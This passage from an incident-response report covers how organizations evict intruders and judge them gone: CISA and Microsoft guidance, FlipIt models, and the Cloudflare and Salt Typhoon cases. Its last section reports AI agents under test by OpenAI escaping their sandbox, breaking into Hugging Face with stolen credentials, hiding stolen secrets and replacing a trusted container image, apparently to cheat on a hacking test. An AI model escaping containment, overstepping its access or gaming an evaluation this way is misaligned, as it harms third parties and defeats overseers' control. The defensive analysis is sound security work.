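staff computers             -> staff passwords
```

The work has to begin with the administrators' workstations and the staff computers, because neither depends on an earlier step. The new workstations are quick to set up, and rebuilding thousands of staff computers can continue alongside the later steps.

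The second and third lines depend on each other. If the team changes the administrator's password first, an intruder on a domain controller can capture the new one. If it cleans the domain controllers first, the intruder can sign in with the old password and infect them again. Neither order works, so the team has to do both while the intruder can't use the password or the controllers. That is the main purpose of cutting the internet link. Microsoft's forest recovery procedure achieves the same thing by restoring one controller on an isolated network.

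Once the loop is broken, the remaining order is simple:

1. The team replaces the krbtgt key and the token-signing key, in either order.
2. It revokes refresh tokens after the tenant has stopped accepting the old signing key.
3. Staff get new passwords after the domain controllers are clean and as soon as their own computers are.

Cloud-only administrator accounts don't appear in the graph because no arrow leads to them from the domain controllers. This is a strong practical reason to use them, since the team can secure the tenant without securing the directory first.

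CISA's order differs from the graph in two places. It puts the krbtgt key reset before any machines are rebuilt, and it doesn't require dedicated administrator workstations until step 7, although it mentions them earlier as part of hardening. By step 7, an administrator has already signed in to reset the key and remove implants. If they used an infected computer, malware could have recorded their password. An agency should have a few clean workstations ready before it cuts the link.

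It is easy to overlook how new passwords will reach employees. Suppose a company creates new passwords for its 6,000 employees on a clean domain controller. Emailing the passwords would expose them to an attacker who had set up a forwarding rule on a mailbox. Checking each employee's identity and handing over a password in person, at two minutes each, would take 25 people an eight-hour day. This is slow but possible, and large companies could divide the work among managers who know their own staff.

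### What recovery needs in theory

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem, in which Alice wants to talk securely to Bob after an attacker has stolen Bob's secrets. Formal models used to exclude this case as hopeless, because the attacker can do anything Bob can. *On Post-Compromise Security* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, 2016) showed that security can return under some conditions, and gave the first definitions of them. *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security* (Garratt, 2018) works through two cases.

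In the milder case, the attacker can use Bob's key for a while but can't copy it, for example because Bob keeps it in an HSM. Alice and Bob set up a shared key by exchanging signed values. If Bob signs only their names and his own value, an attacker with an hour's access to the HSM can have it sign a value the attacker chose, then use that signature to impersonate Bob months later. If Bob must also sign a random number that Alice has just picked, the attacker can't collect a usable signature in advance. Garratt proves that the second version is secure again once the attacker loses access to the HSM.

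Like the stored signature in the first version, certificates that an intruder obtains from a certificate authority's HSM keep working after the intruder loses access to the server.

In the worse case, the attacker has copied Bob's key. Garratt proves that no stateless protocol can recover from this. A protocol is stateless if each session uses only Bob's long-term key, fresh random numbers and public information, with nothing secret carried over from earlier sessions. Recovery becomes possible if the two sides keep a secret from each session and mix it into the next one. In outline, their second session works like this:

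(k₂, s₂) = F(z₂, s₁)

Here s₁ is the secret they kept from the first session, z₂ is a new secret they agree on during the second, and F is a function that nobody can run backwards. F produces k₂, the key for the second session, and s₂, a secret to keep for the third. Suppose that after the first session an attacker copies everything, including s₁ and Bob's key. If the attacker does not interfere in the second session and has not also captured the random numbers used in it, the attacker learns neither z₂ nor s₂ and can no longer pass as Bob in the third. Garratt says in a conference talk, *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol*, that attackers therefore have to strike at once and "keep on attacking" if they want to compromise later sessions.

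An eviction likewise needs at least one exchange that the intruder neither takes part in nor alters, and cutting the internet link is meant to create one. The comparison is limited because these proofs concern pairs of communicating parties, not directories with thousands of accounts. A password reset in AD also behaves more like a stateless protocol, since anyone with the administrator's password can do whatever the administrator can, and the new krbtgt key has no connection with secrets that only the genuine administrators remember. The organization therefore has to bring in something the intruder never had, such as a new computer or a meeting in person.

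Recovery procedures can also let an attacker back in. Messaging apps have to work for people who lose their stored secrets, for instance by restoring an old backup. *Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems* (Cremers, Medinger and Naska, 2024) proves that apps that tolerate such losses can't fully lock out an attacker after a compromise. In Signal, someone who has stolen a user's long-term secrets can start a new session with one of the user's contacts even after the existing sessions have recovered.

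An intruder may also regain access through help-desk resets, emergency accounts or backups. If the help desk identifies callers by employee number and date of birth, an intruder who copied the personnel files can ask for a new password the day after the eviction. The team should change how the help desk verifies callers before it reopens.

### Resetting krbtgt before or after removing implants

CISA resets the krbtgt password in step 2 and removes implants in step 3. Microsoft engineers Shaikh and Garg reset the password only after closing every back door, because an attacker who has reached a domain controller may have built several ways back to it and could easily steal the new key too.

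The two pieces of advice are based on different assumptions. CISA's agencies are offline by the time they reset the key, while Shaikh and Garg don't assume that anyone has cut the connection. Shaikh and Garg's order is clearly right for a network that is still online, because an implant on a domain controller could send out each new key within minutes.

On an isolated network, CISA's order works if no new key can leave before the team has removed everything that might have recorded it.

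- **The network still has a way out.** A supplier's private connection, a forgotten mobile modem or a laptop on a home network could give the intruder access after the cut. CISA notes that the agency has to understand all its internal and external connections before it starts, which is difficult in a large organization.
- **An implant works without instructions.** It could copy the directory every night and wait for a connection. If the team finds and wipes the machine, the copy goes too. If the implant saved the copy on a file server that nobody rebuilds, another implant could send it out after the network reconnects.

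Removing implants first helps only with the implants that the team finds. One that it misses can steal the new key in either order.

CISA's order does save time, because resets in a large directory are slow and the team can remove malware while it waits. The early resets also stop implants from using old forged tickets during the clean-up. The better plan is probably to keep these resets and repeat both after rebuilding the domain controllers, just before the general restart in step 10. The second pair would invalidate any key that an implant recorded during the clean-up. The ten-hour gap between resets normally protects people who are already signed in, but here every machine is about to restart and request new tickets anyway. The team could therefore shorten the gap to the time the first new password takes to reach every controller.

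An agency that disconnects only part of its network should follow Microsoft's order. CISA allows a partial disconnection if the agency can identify every compromised machine and identity and take them offline. It warns that an intruder with stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user, which means few agencies could be sure they meet the condition.

### The price of doing it all at once

The most obvious drawback is the three to five days offline. In a March 2021 note for leaders, CISA called full eviction costly, highly challenging and complex, and suggested hiring outside specialists. A ministry that is offline for five days may be unable to pay benefits or answer the public. CISA therefore asks agencies to assess the effects on critical work beforehand and to involve senior leaders in the planning, because technical staff can't authorize an outage of this size on their own.

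Evicting an intruder in stages is risky, even though it looks cheaper. Suppose a company resets some accounts one weekend, rebuilds a few servers the next and leaves the cloud for the following month. An intruder who loses one foothold knows it has been found, and can use the others to add new ones, steal more data or damage systems before losing access. The intruder can also undo each partial repair, because administrators' passwords give control of domain controllers, and control of a domain controller gives access to administrators' accounts.

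Preparing for an eviction can alert the intruder. CISA wants agencies to tighten firewalls before disconnecting, and an intruder whose connection suddenly stops working may guess why. A careful team could start with changes that are hard to notice, such as extra logging, and leave most of the visible blocks until the last hours. However, the intruder keeps reading mail and copying files while the team prepares. An organization whose most valuable data has not yet been copied may reasonably disconnect at once and investigate offline, accepting a longer outage.

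The deviations that GAO recorded at four agencies suggest that even organizations under a government directive found the full procedure hard to carry out.

### From what to do to how to do it

CISA acknowledges that its 2021 guidance lists actions without explaining how to perform them. Each item under the heading "Rotate all the Secrets" can take days of work. CISA links to instructions from Microsoft and security companies for some items and leaves the rest to the agencies and their contractors.

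According to CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025), defenders lacked a clear understanding of the actions they needed to take. Jermaine Roebuck, who leads threat hunting at CISA, said organizations had struggled with choosing the right steps and with "the correct sequencing of actions." On 30 July 2025 CISA released a free tool to help fill this gap, which MITRE, a non-profit research organization, had built under contract.

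CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* has two parts. COUN7ER is a database of more than 100 countermeasures. Each entry covers the intended result, preparation, risks and procedure, and lists alternatives in case the countermeasure won't work. Playbook-NG is a web application that selects entries from COUN7ER. A defender enters what the intruder did, in ordinary words or as codes from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gets a list of recommended actions to export as a document or spreadsheet. Defenders can also start from CISA's templates for particular campaigns.

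The database supplies much of the missing instruction. Its entry on the krbtgt reset, for example, covers how long to wait between resets and what can go wrong. As an investigation continues, a defender can reload a saved plan in the tool, add new findings and get any countermeasures that CISA has since revised.

The tool may not solve the sequencing problem that Roebuck described. According to CISA's *User Guide*, a playbook provides countermeasures for one or more techniques. A team can't learn from that grouping that its administrators need clean workstations before they reset anything, or that staff passwords should wait until computers are rebuilt. The preparation notes help within a single entry, but for the order across entries, a team would do well to draw its own dependency graph, starting from CISA's 2021 sequence.

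CISA says that Playbook-NG doesn't save what defenders type into it, but an intruder may still see the plan if a defender opens the application on a compromised computer. The team should use one of its clean laptops, and can keep the exported plan there too.

There is little public evidence of how well the tool works. CISA tests the countermeasures in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an imagined incident, and gives no warranty that they will be effective. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, highly recommends the tool to its members, but that doesn't show how well it works in practice. No victim appears to have published an account of a real eviction planned with it. The most useful account would include the order in which the team worked and any steps it had to repeat.

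## How an organization can know that an intruder is out

After evicting an intruder, an organization has to decide when to reconnect the network and when to tell customers that the incident is over. By then its team has removed every foothold it found, replaced the passwords and keys, and seen nothing suspicious since. This is reassuring only to the extent that the team would be likely to notice an intruder who was still there.

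### Why silence is weak evidence

Intruders can destroy the records that would reveal them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the security company's 2025 investigations, describes intruders who clear system logs and disguise changes to files, so that responders can barely reconstruct what the intruders took.

Other records were never made, because routers, remote-access gateways and similar devices usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), intruders put back doors on these devices that routinely survive clean-up and restarts. The devices have so little storage that investigators may find too few traces to confirm an intrusion.

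Many domain controllers are virtual machines, which share a physical host through software called a hypervisor. Mandiant has seen intruders copy a domain controller's virtual disk from the host's storage and extract the AD database from the copy. The domain controller's own logs don't record this, because nobody signed in to it.

Even complete logs may not show whether an intruder is out, because misuse of a stolen password can look like normal work. Mandiant finds that intruders who stay for more than a year often prefer genuine credentials to malware. Intruders can also leave a last foothold unused for months, which gives the organization little or nothing to log.

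Dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and their discovery, gives some idea of how long an organization may have to watch. Mandiant found a median of 14 days in 2025, but that figure combines very different kinds of intruder. Ransomware gangs want their victims to know about the attack, and they announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans hired as remote IT staff. CISA's 60-day period of tightening controls after an eviction is about half as long.

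Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that intruders install on devices without monitoring software, lasted 393 days on average. If an organization found such an intruder on day 393 and kept logs for the standard 90 days, its logs would cover less than a quarter of the intrusion and would not show how it began.

All these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the true dwell times are probably longer.

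### What a quiet month is worth

An organization can use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely it is that an intruder remains after monitoring finds nothing. Suppose 1,000 organizations have just finished an eviction, and 300 of them still have a foothold they missed. Suppose also that a month of monitoring reveals 70% of such footholds and never raises a false alarm. It would find 210 of the 300 footholds, and find nothing at the other 90 organizations or at the 700 clean ones. Of the 790 organizations where it finds nothing, 90 still have an intruder, or about 11%, down from 30% before monitoring.

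If 300 of 1,000 organizations still have an intruder, and a month of monitoring detects the intruder in only 20% of those 300, it finds 60. Of the 940 organizations where monitoring found nothing, 240 still have an intruder. A month without a detection has therefore lowered the risk only from 30% to about 26%.

In general, if p is the chance of a remaining foothold before the quiet month and d is the share of footholds that monitoring would reveal, the chance afterwards is

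p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Chance of a foothold before | Monitoring reveals 20% | Monitoring reveals 70% | Monitoring reveals 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 26% | 11% | 2% |
| 60% | 55% | 31% | 7% |

The starting probability that the intruder still has access is a judgement. It might be 10% after a brief intrusion with full logs, and 60% after a year in which the intruder controlled the directory.

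The detection rate is easier to measure. Testers can plant harmless footholds without telling the monitoring team and count how many the team finds. Ten tests give only a rough estimate, because finding seven is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If the chance that the intruder remains starts at 30%, a quiet month would lower it to between 3% and 22%. Managers should also be wary of assuming a high rate, because in Mandiant's cases the victim's own staff were the first to find signs of the intruder only 52% of the time. In the other cases, outsiders or the attackers told the victim.

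Waiting longer helps less than it seems to, because some footholds may be on devices that the organization doesn't monitor. Suppose there is a 30% risk that the intruder still has a foothold, and each month of monitoring has an independent 70% chance of finding it. Two quiet months would reduce the risk to about 4%. But if half of the possible footholds are on unmonitored devices, one quiet month leaves a risk of 22%, and no number of quiet months can reduce it below about 18%. After the first few months, the organization learns more by monitoring the devices it had left out than by watching the same ones for another quarter.

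### Cloudflare's intrusion in November 2023

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, published an unusually detailed account of how it checked that an intruder was gone. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, traces the intrusion to a break-in the month before at Okta, which sells sign-in services. The Okta intruder obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but left out one token and three service accounts because staff believed nobody used them.

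| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 October | The intruder gets the credentials through Okta |
| 14 November | The intruder tries to get into several Cloudflare systems, some of which refuse |
| 15 November | The intruder enters the internal wiki and the bug database |
| 16 November | The intruder creates an account that looks like an ordinary employee's |
| 22 November | The intruder installs Sliver, a remote-control tool, on the server that runs the bug database |
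| 23 November, 15:58 | The intruder adds a stolen service account to an administrators' group |
| 16:00 | An automatic alert reports the change |
| 16:35 | Staff deactivate the service account |
| 17:23 | Staff find and deactivate the planted account |
| 24 November, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |
| 11:59 | Staff remove Sliver |

The alert came nine days after the intruder started probing and 36 days after the theft from Okta, and only because the intruder changed a group that Cloudflare monitored. Staff had deactivated both accounts by the evening of 23 November, but the intruder was still active 17 hours later.

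Cloudflare then put much of its technical staff on a project called "Code Red", which ran from 27 November to 5 January. The company believed the intruder had reached little, but it wanted to be safe in case its logs had missed something. Staff replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in the global network. The intruder had also tried and failed to reach a server in a new data centre in São Paulo. Cloudflare returned the equipment there to the manufacturers, whose investigators found no trace of the intruder, and replaced it anyway.

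This case was easier than a total compromise because the intruder never controlled Cloudflare's identity system, which rejected the attempted sign-in on 14 November. The new credentials therefore came from systems the company still trusted. These details come from Cloudflare's own account of the incident.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A complete timeline covers every step from the intruder's first entry to their last known activity and explains how they got each credential they used. Hugging Face attempted such a reconstruction after its July 2026 intrusion. The steps that investigators can't explain are the most useful. If an intruder signed in with a database administrator's password and investigators can't tell how the intruder got it, there is probably another compromised machine that they haven't found.

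The timeline also has to go back to the first compromise. In 30% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise, often by another group that specializes in breaking in. In 2025 the median time between the first group's break-in and the second group's access was 22 seconds. If investigators begin with the ransomware gang's first sign-in, they may evict the gang but leave the group that let it in.

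Accounting for credentials means listing every secret that the intruder could have read and recording when staff replaced or deleted each one. Missing even a few can be enough to fail, as Cloudflare's four exceptions show. Staff should delete any credential they believe is unused, because if they are wrong, a program will stop working and somebody will complain. After the November intrusion, Prince and colleagues couldn't confirm whether any of the 76 source-code repositories that the intruder had gathered on a Cloudflare server had left the company's network. They treated them all as stolen and replaced the secrets inside, including the strongly encrypted ones. The list will still be incomplete if a machine is missing from the timeline, because its credentials won't be listed.

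Revoked credentials can help an organization detect an intruder. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, describes a thief who learns that a password has changed by trying it, and who risks discovery each time because many systems log failed sign-ins. An organization can set an alert for any attempt to use a token or certificate it has revoked. Such an attempt suggests that somebody still has the old secret and may have no other way in. Forgotten programs also keep trying old credentials, so staff have to check where each attempt came from. A lack of attempts is only weak evidence that the intruder is out, since an intruder who still has access has no reason to try the old token.

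Administrators can also create a decoy account that no person or program uses, give it a name likely to attract an intruder, such as "backup-admin", and set an alert for any sign-in or ticket request. The account has no legitimate use, so a single event is enough to start an investigation, whereas on an ordinary account it would be lost among thousands. The decoy needs a plausible age and history, because a careful intruder who has copied the directory can see which accounts have never signed in.

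The placement of decoys matters more than their number. Cloudflare's intruder opened 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of 2,059,357 bug reports, so a decoy password on a random page would almost certainly have gone unread. But the intruder had searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", so a page that matched those searches and contained a fake token with an alert on it might have revealed them on 15 or 16 November, a week before the real alert. An untouched decoy doesn't prove that an intruder is gone, because they may have missed or ignored it.

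Rebuilding machines whether or not anything was found on them works even if monitoring is poor, because it removes footholds that nobody has detected. If the organizations in the earlier example rebuild enough to remove four in five of the missed footholds, only 60 of the 1,000 still have an intruder. Even with monitoring that reveals only 20% of footholds, the risk that an intruder remains after a quiet month is then about 5%, less than half the risk with much better monitoring and no rebuilding.

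A rebuild has to include the places where intruders hide. New virtual machines on an infected hypervisor are not clean. Staff often leave out routers because replacing their software interrupts everybody's work. Returning the São Paulo equipment to its manufacturers dealt with possible changes below the operating system, which an ordinary reinstallation would not remove, though it looks excessive for a failed attempt.

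Outside assessors bring experience from other victims and have less reason to hope that the incident is over. Cloudflare brought in the security company CrowdStrike on 26 November to make a separate assessment. CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, and agreed that the last sign of the intruder was at 10:44 on 24 November. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings, because both teams presumably relied on many of the same logs. Both would have missed an intrusion that left no log entry. People outside the organization who have to judge the result also need to see the assessor's report. Prince and colleagues summarize CrowdStrike's conclusions, while US telephone carriers have not shared their assessors' reports.

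### The US carriers and Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*, it deeply penetrated at least nine US telecom companies, including AT&T and Verizon. Officials uncovered the campaign in 2024, after the hackers had reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

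By December 2024, according to Total Telecom, AT&T had said it saw "no activity by nation-state actors in our networks" and Verizon had said it had "contained" the activity. AT&T reported only that it had detected no activity, so the value of its statement depends on how much of the network it could monitor. Verizon's statement doesn't establish that the intruder was out, since a company can contain an intruder without removing them.

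Officials were less confident. The FBI said it could not predict when there would be a "full eviction", according to a 2025 statement by Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. She also quoted Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), as saying "We are still being exploited." At the time, the FCC was withdrawing rules it had introduced after the attack to make carriers protect their networks.

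Government agencies disagreed with one another too. In December 2025 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that some parts of the government thought the hackers were gone, but added, "They have not shown us." The Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* reports that he believes they are still inside. Some of the people he heard from reported no recent evidence of stolen data leaving the networks, but that could also be true if the hackers were still inside and waiting.

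In a letter of 3 February 2026, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*, Senator Cantwell asked for a hearing with both chief executives. Each company had confirmed that Mandiant had assessed its network after the attack, but neither would give Congress the reports. Cantwell also asked Mandiant for the reports but did not receive them, apparently because the carriers had intervened.

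A carrier might reasonably fear publishing a list of its weaknesses, but that doesn't explain why senators can't read it in private. Cantwell's evidence is also weaker than her letter suggests. She writes that the hackers are reportedly "likely still inside", and the footnote, in a copy from the Senate Commerce Committee, cites a news article about Warner's warning. The FBI's and Carr's statements are stronger because they came from agencies with their own information, though both date from 2025.

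Salt Typhoon is also harder to evict than Cloudflare's intruder. Intelligence and security agencies from several countries warned in September 2025 that Chinese state hackers, including this group, modify carriers' large backbone routers to keep long-term access. Investigators find few traces on these routers, and no carrier can reinstall a national network in six weeks. Cantwell cites reports that the carriers have done little so far because of the cost.

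The question was still open in March 2026, when the FBI found suspicious activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026) report in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* that any connection with Salt Typhoon was unclear.

Three Chinese state-owned carriers lost or failed to get US licences between 2019 and 2022, but the orders never required them to remove their equipment or private connections. In August a bipartisan House committee reported 143 active network assets still in US facilities, according to The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks*. The committee also found China Mobile's international network on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers at least 192 times in the days when the campaign became public. It called this evidence "not definitive" and did not accuse the company's US staff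 of taking part. Marc Rogers, a telecom-security veteran, agreed with much of the report but called replacing all the equipment unrealistic.

In November, Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* described a 2022 study, commissioned by CISA, which warned that intruders could compromise US telecom networks from anywhere in the world. This weakness makes a return by the same group more plausible, but it doesn't help establish whether the group ever left. Neither carrier appears to have published its assessment since Cantwell's letter.

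### Re-keying without waiting for evidence

An organization that can't reliably detect intruders can still limit how long they keep access if it replaces its secrets on a schedule. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models the question of how often to do this as a game between a defender and an attacker who compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a whole network. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, such as a password reset for the defender or a new break-in for the attacker. Each move has a cost, and neither player can see who has control except by moving.

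In the simplest version, the defender and the attacker each move at regular intervals, starting at random times. The defender moves at rate a, and the attacker at a lower rate b.

1. The time between two resets is 1/a, and the time between two break-ins is 1/b, which is longer. The chance that a break-in falls between two particular resets is therefore b/a.
2. A break-in is equally likely at any point between the resets, so on average the attacker has control for half of that time.
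3. Multiplying the two gives the attacker's share of the time, b/(2a).

With resets every 90 days and a break-in every 360 days, the attacker stays for 45 days on average and so has control 12.5% of the time. Resetting every 30 days would reduce this to about 4%.

If an attacker breaks in every a days and the defender resets every b days, where a is less than b, the defender has control for a/(2b) of the time. An attacker who breaks in every 30 days against 90-day resets has control for about 83% of the time.

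Resets can also make the attacker give up. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker as much as 60 days of control is worth. If the resets come less than 120 days apart, the average stay is under 60 days and the average break-in loses money. An intelligence service may value access too highly to give up for this reason. Volt Typhoon, another Chinese hacking group, built a new network after a US crackdown, which suggests that such groups do come back. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation against government, defence and critical infrastructure networks.

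#### When the attacker knows the schedule

A real intruder rarely breaks in at random times. A thief whose stolen password stops working can tell that it was changed, and can soon work out that the company resets passwords every 90 days. If the thief steals each new password just after the reset, the company is in control almost none of the time. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend resetting at random intervals, so that the thief can't predict the next reset.

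They also show that frequent resets can waste money. In their illustration, a reset costs $17 of help-desk time and control of an email account is worth about $2 a day. If a stolen password costs the thief only $4, the company does best to reset about every 289 days on average, and it gains very little. If the password costs $20 or more, resetting about every ten days makes it not worth stealing. Companies should therefore spend on making secrets harder to steal and cheaper to replace, as well as on replacing them more often.

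Scheduled replacement is most useful for keys whose theft leaves no trace. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that a thief can use a stolen decryption key to read messages without anyone noticing. A thief who forges signatures with a stolen signing key, however, risks discovery whenever a recipient or the key's owner questions a signature.

#### When a reset does not remove the intruder

The 12.5% figure assumes that each reset removes the intruder. Earlier sections described many ways a reset can fail to do this, such as resetting krbtgt only once, or missing a planted administrator account or a back door on a router. Suppose that the attacker still breaks in every 360 days and the organization still resets every 90 days, but each reset has some chance of failing. An intruder who survives a reset keeps control until the next one, 90 days later.

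| Chance that a reset fails to remove the intruder | Share of the time the intruder has control |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

Even this is optimistic, because it treats the failures as independent. A password reset that misses a planted account in January will miss it again in April and July. Suppose one break-in in five leaves a foothold that the organization's usual reset never removes. The intruder will gain such a foothold after about five break-ins on average, or roughly five years, and will keep control from then on, however often the resets happen.

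Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a version of the game that allows for this, in which the defender can patch a machine or, with more effort, reinstall it. Patching does not remove an attacker who got in through an unpublished flaw. An organization could likewise reset passwords often and, less often, rebuild machines and compare the directory and the cloud tenant with a saved copy of their settings. The less frequent work limits how long an intruder can benefit from a foothold that password resets miss.

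The basic game also has only one resource, but an identity system has many secrets, and several of them are each enough to impersonate anyone. *FlipThem* extends the model to several resources. If an organization has five such keys and an intruder controls each of them 12.5% of the time, independently of the others, the intruder has at least one of them about 49% of the time. Bowers and colleagues suggest splitting a key across several servers so that a thief needs every part. If a key is split into two parts and the same assumptions hold for each part, the intruder has both less than 2% of the time.

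FlipIt measures days of control, so it suits an intruder who wants to keep reading mail. Van Dijk and colleagues distinguish this goal from a one-time mission, such as copying a customer database. Cutting the intruder's stay from 45 days to 15 would not prevent a copy that takes an hour.

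## The July 2026 intrusions at Hugging Face and OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of an isolated test environment and used leaked credentials and software flaws to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models and datasets. They went from one compromised program to administrative access in several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. On 19 July, agents also took hundreds of secrets from OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

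Neither company is reported to have lost control of its company-wide identity system. The agents came closest at Hugging Face, where they found an access token for the company's identity provider on 11 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI's timeline does not show them using it. An administrator's token might have let them create staff accounts, so Hugging Face also needed to check the identity provider's own log.

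Both companies ran the affected software on Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs across a cluster of machines called nodes. Each cluster has its own small identity system, which issues tokens to programs, controls what each program may do, and stores the passwords and keys they need. A cluster's administrator can normally read all these secrets, much as a domain administrator can copy the directory.

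### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

OpenAI found that its agents ran commands on 41 of the production programs that process users' datasets, took full control of at least one node and downloaded four private code repositories. Late on 11 July the agents also read the credential of a connector that Hugging Face used to manage its clusters. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the detailed account that Hugging Face released in late July, several clusters accepted this credential, and a configuration error had given it unrestricted rights in them.

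The two companies' accounts of the credential's reach differ. The summary describes administrator rights in several clusters, while OpenAI confirms administrator-level access to one and the creation of a highly privileged program in another. The summary probably describes what the credential allowed, and OpenAI what it could confirm its agents did. The broader account is the right one for a rotation plan, because the agents could have read the secrets in any cluster where they had the rights to do so.

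The table lists the main credentials the agents took. Its last column is based on how such credentials work, not on what Hugging Face did.

| Stolen credential | What the agents did with it | What would end the access |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cluster credential | Listed about 54 cluster addresses and gained administrative access | A separate credential for each cluster, with fewer rights |
| Token-signing key | Forged a token and downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account | A new signing key, and rejection of the old one |
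| Key to the company's private network | Connected an outside machine to the network | Revoking the key and removing every machine that joined with it |
| Key to the source-code service | Copied private code and proposed a change to it | A new key, and a review of all recent changes |
| Messaging-platform tokens | Accessed the platform | Revoking the tokens |
| Database, cloud and outside-service keys | Read a database and copied data from cloud storage | Replacing each key at the service that issued it |
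| Identity-provider token | No recorded use | Revoking the token and checking the provider's log |

### What Hugging Face revoked and rebuilt

The last action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after its security team had cut network access. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected. It had also begun rotating secrets more widely as a precaution, and it recommended that users replace their access tokens.

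A wider rotation was sensible because the agents hid what they stole. They compressed and scrambled the data before sending it out through ordinary public websites. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that Hugging Face found once it had reproduced the agents' scrambling key. Rotating only the secrets from the first search would have left the other 75% working. Even the second search could find only secrets that the logs had kept.

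The stolen credentials were still unsafe after the intruder was identified. OpenAI could shut down its agents, but they had left stolen data in public places, including datasets on Hugging Face's own site. The security company HiddenLayer used those public repositories to analyze the attack, and other people could have downloaded the same files before anyone removed them.

The signing key needed particular attention because whoever stole it could make a new token whenever the last one expired, as the agents did. The remedies recommended in SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* include limited rights and short-lived credentials. Short lifetimes work well against a stolen token but do much less against a stolen signing key. Hugging Face's disclosure refers to "affected credentials and tokens", which presumably includes the signing key but does not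 name it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass credential rotation and immutable infrastructure (replacing machines from a fixed template instead of repairing them) among the measures that worked. Both are good practice, but the alliance published this judgement on 27 July, two weeks after the agents' last recovered action, which left little time for a missed credential to cause trouble.

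### How Hugging Face judged its models and software clean

In its disclosure, Hugging Face said that its container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) and published packages were "verified clean". It made a weaker claim about its users' public models, datasets and hosted applications, saying only that it had found "no evidence of tampering".

Hugging Face checked its software by comparing digests, which are short codes calculated from files' contents. Any change to a file changes its digest. noze reports that every published image and package matched its expected digest, and that a review found no unauthorized changes to the source code or build instructions.

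Matching digests are good evidence that nobody altered a file after it was built, provided the expected digests came from a record the agents could not edit. They do not reveal earlier changes to the source code or the build machine, because the digest is computed from the finished file. The agents had write access to source code, so the code review mattered as much as the digest checks.

That review needs to cover more than the current code. OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private repository, proposed a change and caused the automatic build system to run a command. The proposal was then closed and its branch deleted, with nothing merged or released. The finding of no unauthorized branches or changes presumably means none remained. Only the code service's audit log would show a deleted branch. Investigators would also want to know which secrets the build machine held while it ran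 the agent's command.

Users' models are harder to check because Hugging Face has no independent record of what they should contain. Each repository keeps a history of changes, but a change made with a stolen token appears under the owner's name. On 10 July an agent found 14 user tokens with permission to write to repositories and shared them with the other agents. Hugging Face rightly advised users to review their recent activity, since owners know which changes they made, but nobody will do this for models whose owners no longer maintain them.

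The agents' purpose offers some reassurance that they did not alter public models. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's belief that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the hacking test, and altering a public model would not have helped with that. Maersk relied on a similar judgement about its attackers when it trusted the surviving copy of its directory. But OpenAI's agents did tamper with software when doing so helped them with the test. They replaced a trusted container image on OpenAI's package server with their own, though OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it.

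According to noze, Hugging Face found that the agents read one internal database without changing it, and that network flow logs rule out bulk copying. Flow logs record how much data passed between machines but not its contents, so they cannot rule out the loss of a few sensitive records. The agents also reached five datasets containing solutions to hacking tests, and the 731 MB file they downloaded was private.

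### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face had far better evidence than most victims, who normally see only the traces an intruder leaves on their own systems. It recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. According to HiddenLayer, these came from Hugging Face's own logs and from logs the agents left on an outside machine they used as a base. The agents' logs also showed activity outside Hugging Face's network, where it had no monitoring.

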